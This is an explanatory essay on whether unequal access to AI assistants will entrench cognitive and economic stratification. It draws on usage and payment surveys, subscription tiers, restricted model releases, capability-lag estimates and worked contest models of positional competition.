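# Will unequal access to AI assistants entrench cognitive and economic stratification?

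## What would it mean for AI access to entrench stratification?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a product that answers questions and does tasks for a person, usually in ordinary written language. People differ in which assistants they can use, how much they can use them and how well they use them. Some economists and policy writers expect these differences to become lasting gaps in knowledge, pay and political influence. Others think AI could give ordinary people abilities that used to take a long and costly education. The two camps often mean different things by "access" and "inequality", so this section defines those terms first.

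### Models, assistants and tiers

Every AI assistant runs on an AI model, a program that developers train on large amounts of data and that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a written answer. An AI agent is an assistant that acts for its user over many steps, for example by bargaining over a price or filing a form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by 29 national governments, also defines agents as working with little or no human oversight. This matters for inequality because users still have to do the work themselves when an assistant only gives advice, whereas someone with ten agents can have ten pieces of work under way at once.

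A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

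Most people use these models through an access tier, a level of service (free, paid, high-priced or approved users only) that determines which model they get and how much they can use it. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a study of AI agents in social science, reports that an ordinary paid tier of Claude cost twenty dollars a month and that one run of the study's sixteen-phase research procedure cost five to fifteen dollars in usage fees. These amounts are trivial for a well-funded department, but they add up for a researcher without a budget.

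### Widening and entrenching

Stratification is a lasting ranking of groups by knowledge, income or influence that tends to pass from parents to children. Cognitive stratification concerns gaps in what people know and can do, and economic stratification concerns gaps in pay and wealth. Economic stratification is already steep in the United States. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a US Federal Reserve governor, reports that the top fifth of households received 52% of income in 2024, while the bottom fifth received 3%. Wealth is even more unequal, with the top tenth of households holding 59% of it and the bottom half holding less than 3%. Wealth gaps also reinforce themselves, since owners reinvest their returns while households that live on wages have little to reinvest.

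New technologies often widen gaps between people, but a gap is entrenched only if it outlasts the early period of high prices and passes from parents to children. The size of a gap therefore doesn't determine whether it is entrenched. Asia Times' *Token inequality* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the BlackBerry was a corporate status symbol, email a workplace privilege and broadband an office luxury before each became ordinary. Those gaps opened and then narrowed.

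Asia Times argues that AI will break from the old pattern because companies are pulling back from the generous free tiers of the early years. If so, that would meet the condition about prices but leave open whether any advantage passes to the next generation.

### From access to a lasting gap

Unequal access to AI leads to stratification only through a chain of steps, any of which can fail. People with better access must use AI more, learn to use it well through that use, and produce better work as a result. That work must then earn them better grades or wages, and the advantage must last long enough to shape the next generation's chances.

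Two hypothetical sixteen-year-olds, Ines and Callum, have the same teachers and the same marks. Ines's parents pay for an expensive AI subscription, while Callum uses a free tier that cuts him off after a few dozen messages.

The chain breaks at its first step, access, if their school buys every pupil the same licence or runs a good open-weight model on its own machines. Ines's subscription then gives her little advantage.

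**Amount of use.** Ines may have the better tier and open it twice a month, while Callum runs into his limit every evening. Internet scholars long ago named unequal access the first-level digital divide, and differences in frequency, purpose and skill among people who already had access the second-level divide. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) recounts that more advantaged people spent more of their time online on email and news, while less advantaged people spent more of it on social media and entertainment. Whether AI use will divide people the same way is an open question.

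**Use skill** is the ability to instruct an assistant, check its output and build on it. Practice seems to help. Anthropic studied over a million Claude conversations in early 2026 and found that people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10% higher success rate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war*. Anthropic's researchers concede that the difference may instead exist because more sophisticated people signed up first. Axios describes the finding as a skills gap hardening into a class gap, which greatly overstates it. If practice explains the difference, today's newcomers can gain the same experience by using Claude for six months.

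Training may matter more than time spent with an assistant. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports that among Italian adults, income and education helped determine who started using AI chatbots. Among those who had started, background no longer had a consistent influence, and productive use was associated with training and skill. But training is also unequally spread, so family background may affect productive use through it. Callum could still overtake Ines if he questions each answer and she copies hers out.

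**Quality of output.** For unequal access to entrench stratification, better models have to produce noticeably better work, and on many school tasks they may not. *FairTutor* (2026), a study of AI tutoring on a tight budget, found that a cheap model's answers to students' questions scored within half a point of a premium model's on 78% of questions. Sending only the hard questions to the premium model raised average quality but lowered that share to 72%. A higher average can therefore hide a growing number of students who get noticeably worse answers. The study scored the answers but did not measure what students learned from them.

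**Reward.** Suppose Ines does hand in better essays. If her grade rests on an exam that she sits without AI, the essays earn her nothing directly. If every applicant to her chosen university has a polished personal statement, polish no longer gives her an advantage. Autor (2024) explains in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that expertise earns a premium only when a task needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the controllers' median pay was $132,250 and the guards' was $33,380, because hardly anyone can do the first job and almost anyone can do the second. Some rewards, such as a place at a selective university, depend entirely on being ahead of others. Economists call these positional goods.

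**Persistence.** Suppose Ines wins the place, but five years later both of them work for firms that supply the same assistant, and Callum catches up within months. Her lead could even reverse if she has spent those years on cognitive offloading (handing mental effort to a machine) and he has not. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a related tension among 20 professionals. Experts more often broke tasks down, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often delegated tasks and pasted the results. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to finish fewer tasks. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that the habits that produce the best output this week may not build lasting ability.

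Stratification becomes entrenched if Ines's place leads to a better job, that job pays for her children's tutors and AI subscriptions, and Callum's children start where he did.

Because the links work in series, small differences in how much of the gap each one passes on compound into a large difference at the end. Suppose each of the five links after access passes on four-fifths of the gap that reaches it. Only about a third of the original gap remains (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each link instead enlarges the gap by a fifth, the final gap is about two and a half times the original. Both ratios are invented, but they show how two people can agree about who has AI today and still make opposite forecasts.

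### Availability, quality and quantity

"Access" covers several things that money can buy. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) separates them for AI agents, defining agentic inequality as disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number.

*Availability* is whether a person can use even one agent, and it has two layers. Structural availability depends on whether a company offers the agent where the person lives, whether the law permits it and whether the infrastructure exists to run it. Accessibility depends on whether the person can afford the agent, has the digital literacy to operate it and can use it in a language they speak. Access to a model is not enough, because a working agent also needs software that connects the model to tools and keeps it on task.

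*Quality* covers an agent's core intelligence, speed, reliability, use of tools and disposition (an aggressive agent may negotiate well but do badly in customer service). Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most, because intelligence determines how hard a task the agent can manage and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. These components can also change independently. Falling prices may make intelligence cheap while platforms and banks still control what an agent can connect to.

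*Quantity* is how many agents a person can run. Several agents can try different approaches to a problem in parallel, and research that Sharp and colleagues cite finds larger gains from this on harder tasks. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent. But returns fall sharply when the agents are alike and their work overlaps. Someone who pays for a hundred copies of the same agent gets much less than a hundred times the benefit, which somewhat limits the advantage of a large budget.

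These dimensions mostly describe the early links of the chain. Sharp and colleagues accept that people with formally equal access can still benefit very unequally, because the knowledge needed to turn an agent's output into something valuable is unevenly spread. They also point to dependence. People with few alternatives are likely to rely on agents most heavily, so a poor answer or an interrupted service does them more harm.

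They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. Someone who delegates to many agents is more like a manager with a workforce than a worker with a better tool. Agents can also bid or negotiate against one another for their users, so one user may get a worse deal because another has a better agent.

### The rival predictions

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents could deepen existing divides or reduce them, depending on design and policy. They expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses, because companies that profit from selling better performance have an incentive to keep a gap between tiers. Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues more bluntly in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the divide in access to tokens, the small units of text by which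 AI companies measure use. Tech Policy Press' *To avoid a tokenocracy, ensure popular access to AI systems* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical taqueria owner in Texas. A landlord's lawyer, an insurer and a competitor all use AI against her interests, while she has a free chatbot that times out.

Autor argues the opposite from economic history. Computers made information cheap, which raised the value of the people who turn information into decisions, mostly graduates. They also automated much of the clerical and production work in the middle of the pay scale, and inequality rose for four decades. AI could reverse this because it can support judgement itself, so workers with some foundational training could take on tasks that now belong to doctors, lawyers and software engineers. Autor presents this as attainable, not as a forecast. Access may do little good without the foundational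 training, which he illustrates with a pneumatic nail gun that saves a roofer time but puts a home hobbyist at risk of injury.

His own account of expertise raises a harder problem, because expert work is no longer scarce if AI lets many more people do it. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that when automation removes the hardest tasks from an occupation, more people qualify for what remains, which tends to lower wages. When automation removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify and pay rises for those who stay. AI could therefore narrow the gap in what people can do without giving newcomers the incomes that the old experts enjoyed, so cognitive and economic stratification need separate evidence.

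The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both think skills and institutions matter as well as access. They disagree about what AI will become. Several studies have found levelling, meaning that the performance gap between stronger and weaker people narrows when both use AI. Sharp and colleagues reply that those studies tested tools under a worker's direction, and that the effect may not last once agents run whole workflows. This is a serious objection, and it becomes stronger as agents spread.

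### How to read an effect

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers decide by lottery who gets the AI. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average at the start, which avoids the problem with Anthropic's six-month users, who may have been different to begin with. Researchers often report the result in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's scores are. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 58th from the bottom, and an effect of 0.5 to about 69th.

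An average effect alone cannot show whether a gap is closing. Suppose two equal-sized groups of pupils start one standard deviation apart. If AI raises the weaker group by 0.3 standard deviations and the stronger by 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.8. If the effects are reversed, the gap grows to 1.2, although the average gain is still 0.2. An experiment that ends after a few weeks can test the links up to quality of output, but it provides little evidence about persistence.

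## Who has access to which AI now?

About half of American adults have used an AI chatbot, roughly 3% of households pay for one, and a much smaller set of organisations can use models that no consumer subscription includes. People who pay for a chatbot don't always have better access than people who don't. A bank analyst who has never bought a subscription may work all day with one of the best public models on the bank's account, while a freelance translator pays $20 a month for more limited access.

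### Use

Estimates of how many people use AI depend on the question. Pew surveyed 5,119 Americans and found that 49% had ever used a chatbot and 24% used one daily (Illingworth, 2026, *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*). More than half of US consumers use generative AI, a broader category that includes image and music tools, according to PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026).

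Differences by income are clearest in which assistant people use. The best evidence comes from a survey that the research group Epoch AI ran with the polling firm Ipsos in three waves in March and April 2026. Ipsos drew about 5,000 respondents from a standing panel that it recruits by sampling home addresses, rather than from an open online poll. Respondents named the services they had used in the past week. Epoch excluded 43 people who claimed to use "Clarity AI", which does not exist, and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

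| Household income of weekly users | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 or more | Relative likelihood of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.4% | 13.7% | 79.8% | 6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14.6% | 21.7% | 63.7% | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT | 17.2% | 22.5% | 60.3% | 1.7 |
| Grok | 21.6% | 22.2% | 56.2% | 1.2 |
| Google Gemini | 19.6% | 24.4% | 55.9% | 1.4 |
| Meta AI | 32.1% | 31.4% | 36.5% | 0.5 |
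| All US adults | 24% | 26% | 50% | |

In the last column, a value of 2 means that an adult in a household earning $100,000 or more is twice as likely to use the service weekly as an adult in a household earning under $50,000. Claude's figure is imprecise, because only 201 respondents used Claude and perhaps a dozen of them lived in the poorer households, but there is little doubt that adults in the richer households are more likely to use it. Meta AI, which is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the only one of the six services whose users are poorer than the country as a whole.

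Lower-income adults do use AI, but they are more likely to encounter it as a feature of a social app. The income shares count anyone who opened a service in the week measured, so they don't distinguish paying users from free ones.

Access at work also varies by industry. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of US employees, found in August 2026 that 16% used AI daily in their jobs, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Of all employees, 49% said their organisation had integrated AI into its practices. People in well-paid industries are therefore more likely to get regular practice during working hours, at their employer's expense. These figures don't show whether that practice leads to a lasting difference in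 skill at using AI.

These figures are all for the United States. In other countries, people may lack access because the service isn't offered there. For the most capable models, nationality has started to matter more directly, through the lists of approved users described below.

### Payment

Card records don't depend on people remembering what they use. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) reports that about 3% of the bank's households pay for AI. The median paying household spent $20 in February 2026. About 60% of payers spent $20 or less a month, and 7% spent over $100.

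*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of records, covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. It found that 2.9% of US consumers paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok in April 2026, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. PNC, another bank, found about 2% of households paying, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. PYMNTS reports that an October analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found 4.5% of consumers paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. These estimates cover different populations and dates. Because PNC's share had grown by about 155% in a year, the true figure in late 2026 is probably nearer the top of that range.

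Egan and colleagues found that consumers earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay for AI as those earning under $50,000. Age mattered about as much, since people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

Consumer Edge, a company that analyses card spending, says the income gap in paid AI use is growing. In the first quarter of 2026, about 5% of cardholders earning $150,000 or more paid for AI, against 2.4% to 3.7% in the lower income bands. The gap between the highest and lowest groups had grown from 1.4 percentage points to 2.6 in a year. But these figures imply that the share paying rose from about 2.5% to 5% in the top group and from about 1.1% to 2.4% in the bottom group, so the top group was 2.3 times as likely to pay in 2025 and 2.1 times as likely in 2026. The gap in percentage points has to widen when adoption doubles in every group, so this is weak evidence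 that poorer households are falling behind for good.

Spending on AI differs far more among the people who pay for it than between them and everyone else. According to PYMNTS, the top 1% of consumer AI spenders averaged $903 a month in August 2026, up 80% in 18 months and about 45 times what the median household in the Bank of America records spent. The money went on tools for building products. If one consumer in twenty spends anything on AI, the top 1% of spenders are one consumer in two thousand. They look more like small businesses than like Ines's parents, and a student is unlikely to compete with many of them.

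Subscribers also come and go. PNC reports an average subscription of seven months, which CBS News presents as a sign of loyalty. Egan and colleagues see similar behaviour as a sign of weak loyalty, since only 20% to 45% of a provider's subscribers remain after a year, a lower rate than for many other subscription products. People switch more around major model releases. This turnover matters a good deal for entrenchment, because a shifting group of subscribers has less chance to build up an advantage over the years than a fixed one would.

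Personal card data miss much of the spending on AI. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and about 20% of Anthropic's, so most of Anthropic's sales go to organisations. An employee with a company licence counts as a non-payer in all of these datasets.

### What the tiers buy

The standard price for a good assistant has settled at around $20 a month, though there are cheaper plans and a much more expensive one. These prices are from spring and early summer 2026.

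| Assistant | Free version | Paid plans, per month |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, with message limits | $8 (Go), $20 (Plus), $100 (Pro) |
| Claude | Yes, with less usage | $17 (Pro), $100 (Max) |
| Gemini | Yes | Entry plan $4.99, cut from $7.99 in June |
| Meta AI | Yes | First paid plans, from $7.99 |

The ChatGPT and Claude prices come from CBS News, and the Google and Meta prices from PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI was considering large cuts. Egan and colleagues think this price competition will continue as long as no provider pulls well ahead of the others in quality. They built a statistical model of demand from the card data and estimated that consumers are very sensitive to price and care much more about having some AI service than about having a particular one. A company that raised prices would therefore lose customers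 to its rivals.

Free users mainly get fewer messages. *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that OpenAI let them send ten messages to its default model every five hours before moving them to a weaker one, while the $20 plan allowed up to 1,280 messages a day. A free user who used every window around the clock could send 48 a day, so the paid maximum is about 27 times higher. Few people come near either daily maximum, but someone in the middle of a long piece of work easily reaches the ten-message limit and then has to wait or continue with the weaker model.

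OpenAI has also been testing advertisements on the free and $8 plans. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that the company would probably always offer a free ChatGPT. He did not promise a free version of its eventual successor, an agent that would act as a personal assistant and might cost too much to give away. If Sharp and colleagues are right about delegation, lacking that agent would hurt free users more than lacking any other product.

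For now, most people may not think they lose much by going without chatbots. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, describes an experiment in which people were offered money to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average sum they required was $124.50 and the median was $11.40, up from $98 and $3.40 the previous July. Half of users would therefore give up all chatbots for a month for less than the price of one standard subscription. The average is much higher because a minority value chatbots very highly. The median more than tripled in eight months, however, so low valuations may not last.

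### Permission

Some models are not for sale to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong abilities in cybersecurity, and gave it only to selected companies that could use it to find and repair flaws in their software. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model. By November Anthropic had made restricted access a standing arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

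This restriction doesn't affect Ines or Callum, since neither wants to probe a power company's software. But a small security firm that fails to get approval may have to compete with larger firms that have the tool.

AI laboratories also keep some models to themselves. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A firm that did so would be the only user of the best AI, and everyone else, rich or poor, would be at the same disadvantage.

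In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that such arrangements will become normal for three reasons. First, developers have grounds to hold back models that have dangerous capabilities or that rivals could distill, meaning train a cheaper model on their outputs. If a competitor can copy a model within six months, its developer has only those six months to earn back the cost, so developers will check customers' identities more strictly and restrict what they can do. Second, computing power is scarce. A software company can supply another copy of a program for almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could be serving somebody else. Third, Leicht expects the US government, once it has a formal say over who gets access, to use that power in bargaining with other countries.

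Leicht outlines the order in which groups would get access to a future model. American security agencies would come first, then trusted defenders, most of them US firms, then companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it a few months after development, through a chatbot or coding product with usage limits. They would get practically unlimited access only once the next model had started through the same stages. The partners on Anthropic's first Mythos list were a limited selection of US corporations, which gives some support to the prediction that US organizations would get access first.

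AI companies rationed access because of limited computing power before they restricted it for security reasons. Turley says that OpenAI first introduced subscriptions to keep ChatGPT usable under heavy demand, and that making money was a side effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested selling AI like electricity, with a bill that depends on use. Metering would remove the cut-off that interrupts Callum in the evening, but each extra question would cost money.

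Leicht accepts that AI gets cheaper very fast, but argues that a falling price for last year's capability does not make this year's best model cheap, and that "frontier capabilities have grown more expensive month-to-month for years now". Both claims can be true, and which one matters depends on whether a person needs a model that is good enough or one as good as an opponent's. Leicht has the second case in mind, with firms competing against firms and defenders against attackers, but for most private uses a good enough model is closer to what people need.

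Anthropic's November release also complicates Leicht's forecast that the public would get top models months after approved organisations. The public got a version of the top model on the same day, though with certain uses blocked. The internal models, however, support the forecast. Egan and colleagues are optimistic about prices because consumers can switch, so their case would be weaker if the leading companies stopped offering comparable models to everyone.

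### What a six-month lag costs

Open-weight models set a minimum level of access, because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Leicht estimates that fast followers such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek are 6 to 9 months behind the frontier, within the Singapore Consensus range of 3 to 12 months for open-weight models. The lag is harder to estimate for free users of commercial assistants, who get a better model for a few messages and then a weaker one. Six months is a reasonable working estimate.

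Converting a lag in months into a gap in capability requires a measure of how fast models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. At that rate, a model *L* months behind has a horizon 2^(−*L*/3.6) times the frontier's, which is 0.56 for three months, 0.31 for six and 0.10 for twelve.

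Suppose the best model has a horizon of 24 hours and the model six months behind has one of about 7.6 hours. The user of the weaker model can get more than a third of the benefit, because the horizon is only the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and both models do much better on shorter tasks. To illustrate this with a simple invented rule, let the odds of success equal the model's horizon divided by the length of the task.

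| Length of task | Frontier model succeeds | Model six months behind succeeds | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 0.92 |
| 8 hours | 75% | 49% | 0.65 |
| 24 hours | 50% | 24% | 0.48 |
| 100 hours | 19% | 7% | 0.36 |

On an hour's homework, the older model does 92% as well as the newer one. That figure falls towards a third only on tasks so long that both models usually fail. Most of what people ask an assistant to do is short, so the lag makes little difference to them, though it matters a lot to someone who wants to hand over a week of programming. A user can also cut a long job into pieces that the weaker model can manage, but that takes skill and time.

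There are further reasons to distrust the "third". Lewis argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that a benchmark can rank models but cannot measure how many times better one is than another. A small rise in score might reflect a large gain in what a model can do, or almost none. The time horizon helps because it has a natural unit, hours, but an hour of human work isn't a unit of benefit. Ten hours spent on a report that nobody reads are worth less than ten minutes spent spotting a dangerous drug interaction.

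The speed of progress also depends on the kind of work. In METR's latest tests, models were weaker on tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People with older models are at no disadvantage on tasks that even the newest model can't do.

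Progress on real work may be slower too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts that extend METR's measure with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those recorded at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The task lengths recorded at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the length of real tasks that models can handle doubled only once a year, a model six months behind the newest one could handle tasks 71% as long.

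This concerns a person working alone on a task with a fixed standard of success. In a lawsuit or a bidding war, someone using a slightly weaker model could do nearly as good a job as the other side and still lose the case or the bid.

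## When does one person's advantage make another worse off?

If Ines learns chemistry with a better assistant than Callum has, he can still learn chemistry. But if they both apply for the last place on a degree course, her better application lowers his chance of getting in. The degree place is a positional good. Economists and philosophers use that term in at least three ways, and the definition affects which uses of AI look harmful.

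### Three meanings of "positional"

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He contrasted a material economy, where rising productivity lets people make more each year, with a positional economy of things that are scarce for physical or social reasons or that get worse as more people use them. Hirsch never gave a tidy definition, so *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs one. It defines positional goods as scarce goods whose supply, at least in the short or medium term, is fixed or can grow only slightly without a loss of quality. Examples include Old Master paintings, leadership jobs, and "undiscovered" holiday spots, which lose their appeal once enough tourists find them. These goods are positional because people get them by ranking high in something else, usually money or qualifications.

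The American economist Robert Frank instead calls a good positional if its value depends fairly heavily on how it compares with other goods of the same kind. For example, a suit that looks smart among cheap suits looks shabby among expensive ones.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2006) define positional goods as goods whose absolute value to their owners depends on how much they have compared with others. Their main examples are education, legal representation and the means of political influence. A master's student learns the same things whatever other people have studied, but the degree is worth less in a job interview if the other candidates have doctorates.

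The definitions disagree about quite ordinary things, as some of Tyssedal's examples show.

| Good | Hirsch | Frank | Brighouse and Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the seashore | Yes, the coast is limited | No, people enjoy the sea for itself | No |
| Headphones | No, factories can make more | Yes, they sound worse after a better pair | No, the owner's rank doesn't matter |
| Health | No | No, people mostly value it for itself | Yes, in part, since healthier applicants have an edge in getting jobs |
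| High social status | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's definition is more basic than Brighouse and Swift's, because education gives people a competitive advantage only when attractive jobs are scarce. People often use the goods Brighouse and Swift describe to compete for the goods Hirsch describes. He would keep Frank's definition alongside Hirsch's, because comparison and fixed supply are different causes of wasteful competition.

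Companies can supply more AI assistance every year, so it isn't a positional good in Hirsch's sense. The most capable models are in short supply for now, but Tyssedal points out that a fixed supply matters little when people have a good substitute. For most homework, a six-month-old model is a good substitute. People can still use an assistant to compete for something in fixed supply, so whether Ines's advantage hurts Callum depends mostly on what she uses it for.

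*Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) notes that sellers commonly offer positional goods in tiers, and that in pure cases, such as priority boarding, the tiers cost virtually the same to produce and differ only in the rank they confer. More expensive AI tiers, by contrast, use more computing power and do more for the subscriber. But a subscriber who uses the top tier to win a contest is paying partly for its advantage over the free one.

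### What happens when too many people want a fixed prize

One of the three outcomes Hirsch described is crowding. Families move to a suburb for quiet and open country, other families follow, and the next suburb cuts the first one off from the fields. AI could crowd employers' inboxes in the same way. If every applicant can write to every employer in an evening, employers will spend less time on each letter.

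A second outcome is an auction, which happens when property rights or rules limit access. Hirsch's example was land for leisure, which goes to whoever can pay most. A household can become richer and still be outbid, because the other bidders have become richer too.

The outcome most relevant to AI is what Hirsch called a longer obstacle course. As more people qualify for leadership jobs, employers screen harder, and candidates spend extra years in education to reach jobs that once required less. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the academic job market and finds this result. Each applicant does better by adopting AI, so they all adopt it, standards rise, and everyone works harder to keep the same rank. The model assumes a tournament, so it can't show that real admissions work this way, but it does show that the gains can disappear even when everyone acts sensibly.

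Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game. Tyssedal points out that this is not strictly true of a good in *nearly* fixed supply, which can expand a little without anybody losing. Hirsch's larger point was that positional competition tends to be worse than zero-sum, because people use up time and money without creating any more of the good they are competing for.

He also thought that growth makes the problem worse, because once people have enough food and clothing, they turn to things that growth cannot make more plentiful. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) starts from the same premise, that positional contests become more prominent as societies become richer. If AI makes ordinary goods and services much cheaper, people may put more effort into competing for the things that remain scarce.

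### A contest with numbers

Economists' standard model for this kind of rivalry is the contest, in which people spend money or effort to raise their chance of winning a prize and don't get back what they spent if they lose (Corchón, *The theory of contests*). Lawsuits, elections and lobbying are examples.

Suppose Ines and Callum compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them. Ines spends *x* and Callum spends *y*, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effective effort. Without AI, Ines's chance is *x*/(*x* + *y*), so on average she nets

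100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Ines should keep spending as long as one more unit raises her average winnings by more than 1. If she spends *x* and Callum spends *y*, an extra unit raises her chance of winning by about *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so she stops when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Likewise, Callum stops when 100*x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*. Replacing *y* with *x* gives 100/(4*x*) = 1, so each spends 25. Each wins half the time, collects 50 on average and nets 25. Neither can do better by changing only their own spending. If Ines spent 26, her chance would rise to 26/51, or 50.98%, so she would spend 1 more to gain an average of 0.98.

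Now Ines gets an assistant that doubles the effect of her effort. Her chance of winning becomes 2*x*/(2*x* + *y*). She stops spending when 200*y*/(2*x* + *y*)² = 1, and Callum stops when 200*x*/(2*x* + *y*)² = 1. Together, these conditions again give *x* = *y*, so 200*x*/(3*x*)² = 1 and *x* = 200/9, or about 22.2. Ines wins two times in three and nets about 44.4 on average (66.7 − 22.2), while Callum nets about 11.1 (33.3 − 22.2).

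If Callum gets the same assistant, the doubling cancels out, because 2*x*/(2*x* + 2*y*) equals *x*/(*x* + *y*).

| Who has the assistant | Each spends | Ines's chance | Ines nets | Callum nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Ines only | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Both | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

When only Ines has the assistant, she gains 19.4 and Callum loses 13.9. Her gain is larger than his loss because both people put in less effort when a contest is uneven, as Baik found in *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players*. The shift in the odds moves 16.7 from Callum to Ines, and each of them saves 2.8 in effort.

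Now suppose the assistant costs 10 instead of being free. If Callum doesn't have one, buying it raises Ines's net from 25 to 34.4. If he does, buying it raises her net from 11.1 to 15. She is better off buying it in either case, and so is he, so they both end up with 15, although each would have had 25 if neither had bought it. The same thing happens at any price below 13.9. The amount people will pay for an assistant can therefore exceed what it is worth to them as a group. In the Stanford experiment described earlier, some of the money people demanded to give up chatbots for a month may have been compensation for falling behind.

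Larger contests leave even less for the contestants. When *N* equal contestants compete and each unit of effort costs the same, together they spend (*N* − 1)/*N* of the prize's value trying to win it, a standard result that *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) restates. Ten applicants competing for a prize worth 100 would each spend 9 and net 1 on average. The waste is smaller if each additional hour of effort costs more than the one before.

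The exact figures depend on the formula and on people responding to it sensibly, which they don't always do. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) reports that in uneven contests, weaker contestants cut their effort while stronger ones raised theirs, although the model predicts that stronger contestants would ease off. If Ines did the same, Callum would net less than 11.1. The direction of the effect is better supported. In research that Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) review in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, greater strength raises a contestant's own chance and payoff and lowers the opponent's.

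### When the weaker tool still leaves someone better off

So far, AI has only determined who wins the contest. But Callum also gets things from his assistant that don't depend on Ines, such as finally understanding an equation. These absolute gains can outweigh what he loses in the contest.

Suppose Ines's effort is *r* times as effective as Callum's. The same steps as before show that each spends 100*r*/(1 + *r*)² and that Callum nets 100/(1 + *r*)². He netted 25 before AI, so he is now better off if his absolute gain exceeds 25 − 100/(1 + *r*)².

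| Ines's advantage (*r*) | Callum's chance | Callum nets from the contest | Absolute gain he needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 44% | 19.8 | 5.2 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 16 | 9 |
| 2 | 33% | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 | 21 |

A weaker tool gives Callum an absolute gain and also reduces Ines's advantage, *r*. Suppose her assistant doubles the effect of her effort while his free one multiplies the effect of his by 1.6. Then *r* is only 2/1.6 = 1.25. If his assistant also gives him an absolute gain of 10, he ends up with 29.8, more than the 25 he had before AI.

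He can still fall behind Ines. If her better assistant gives her an absolute gain of 15, she ends up with 45.9. They were level before AI, and now she leads by 16.1 even though he has gained. Someone worried about poverty might accept that outcome, but someone worried about stratification has more reason to object, because Ines can use her lead to help her children.

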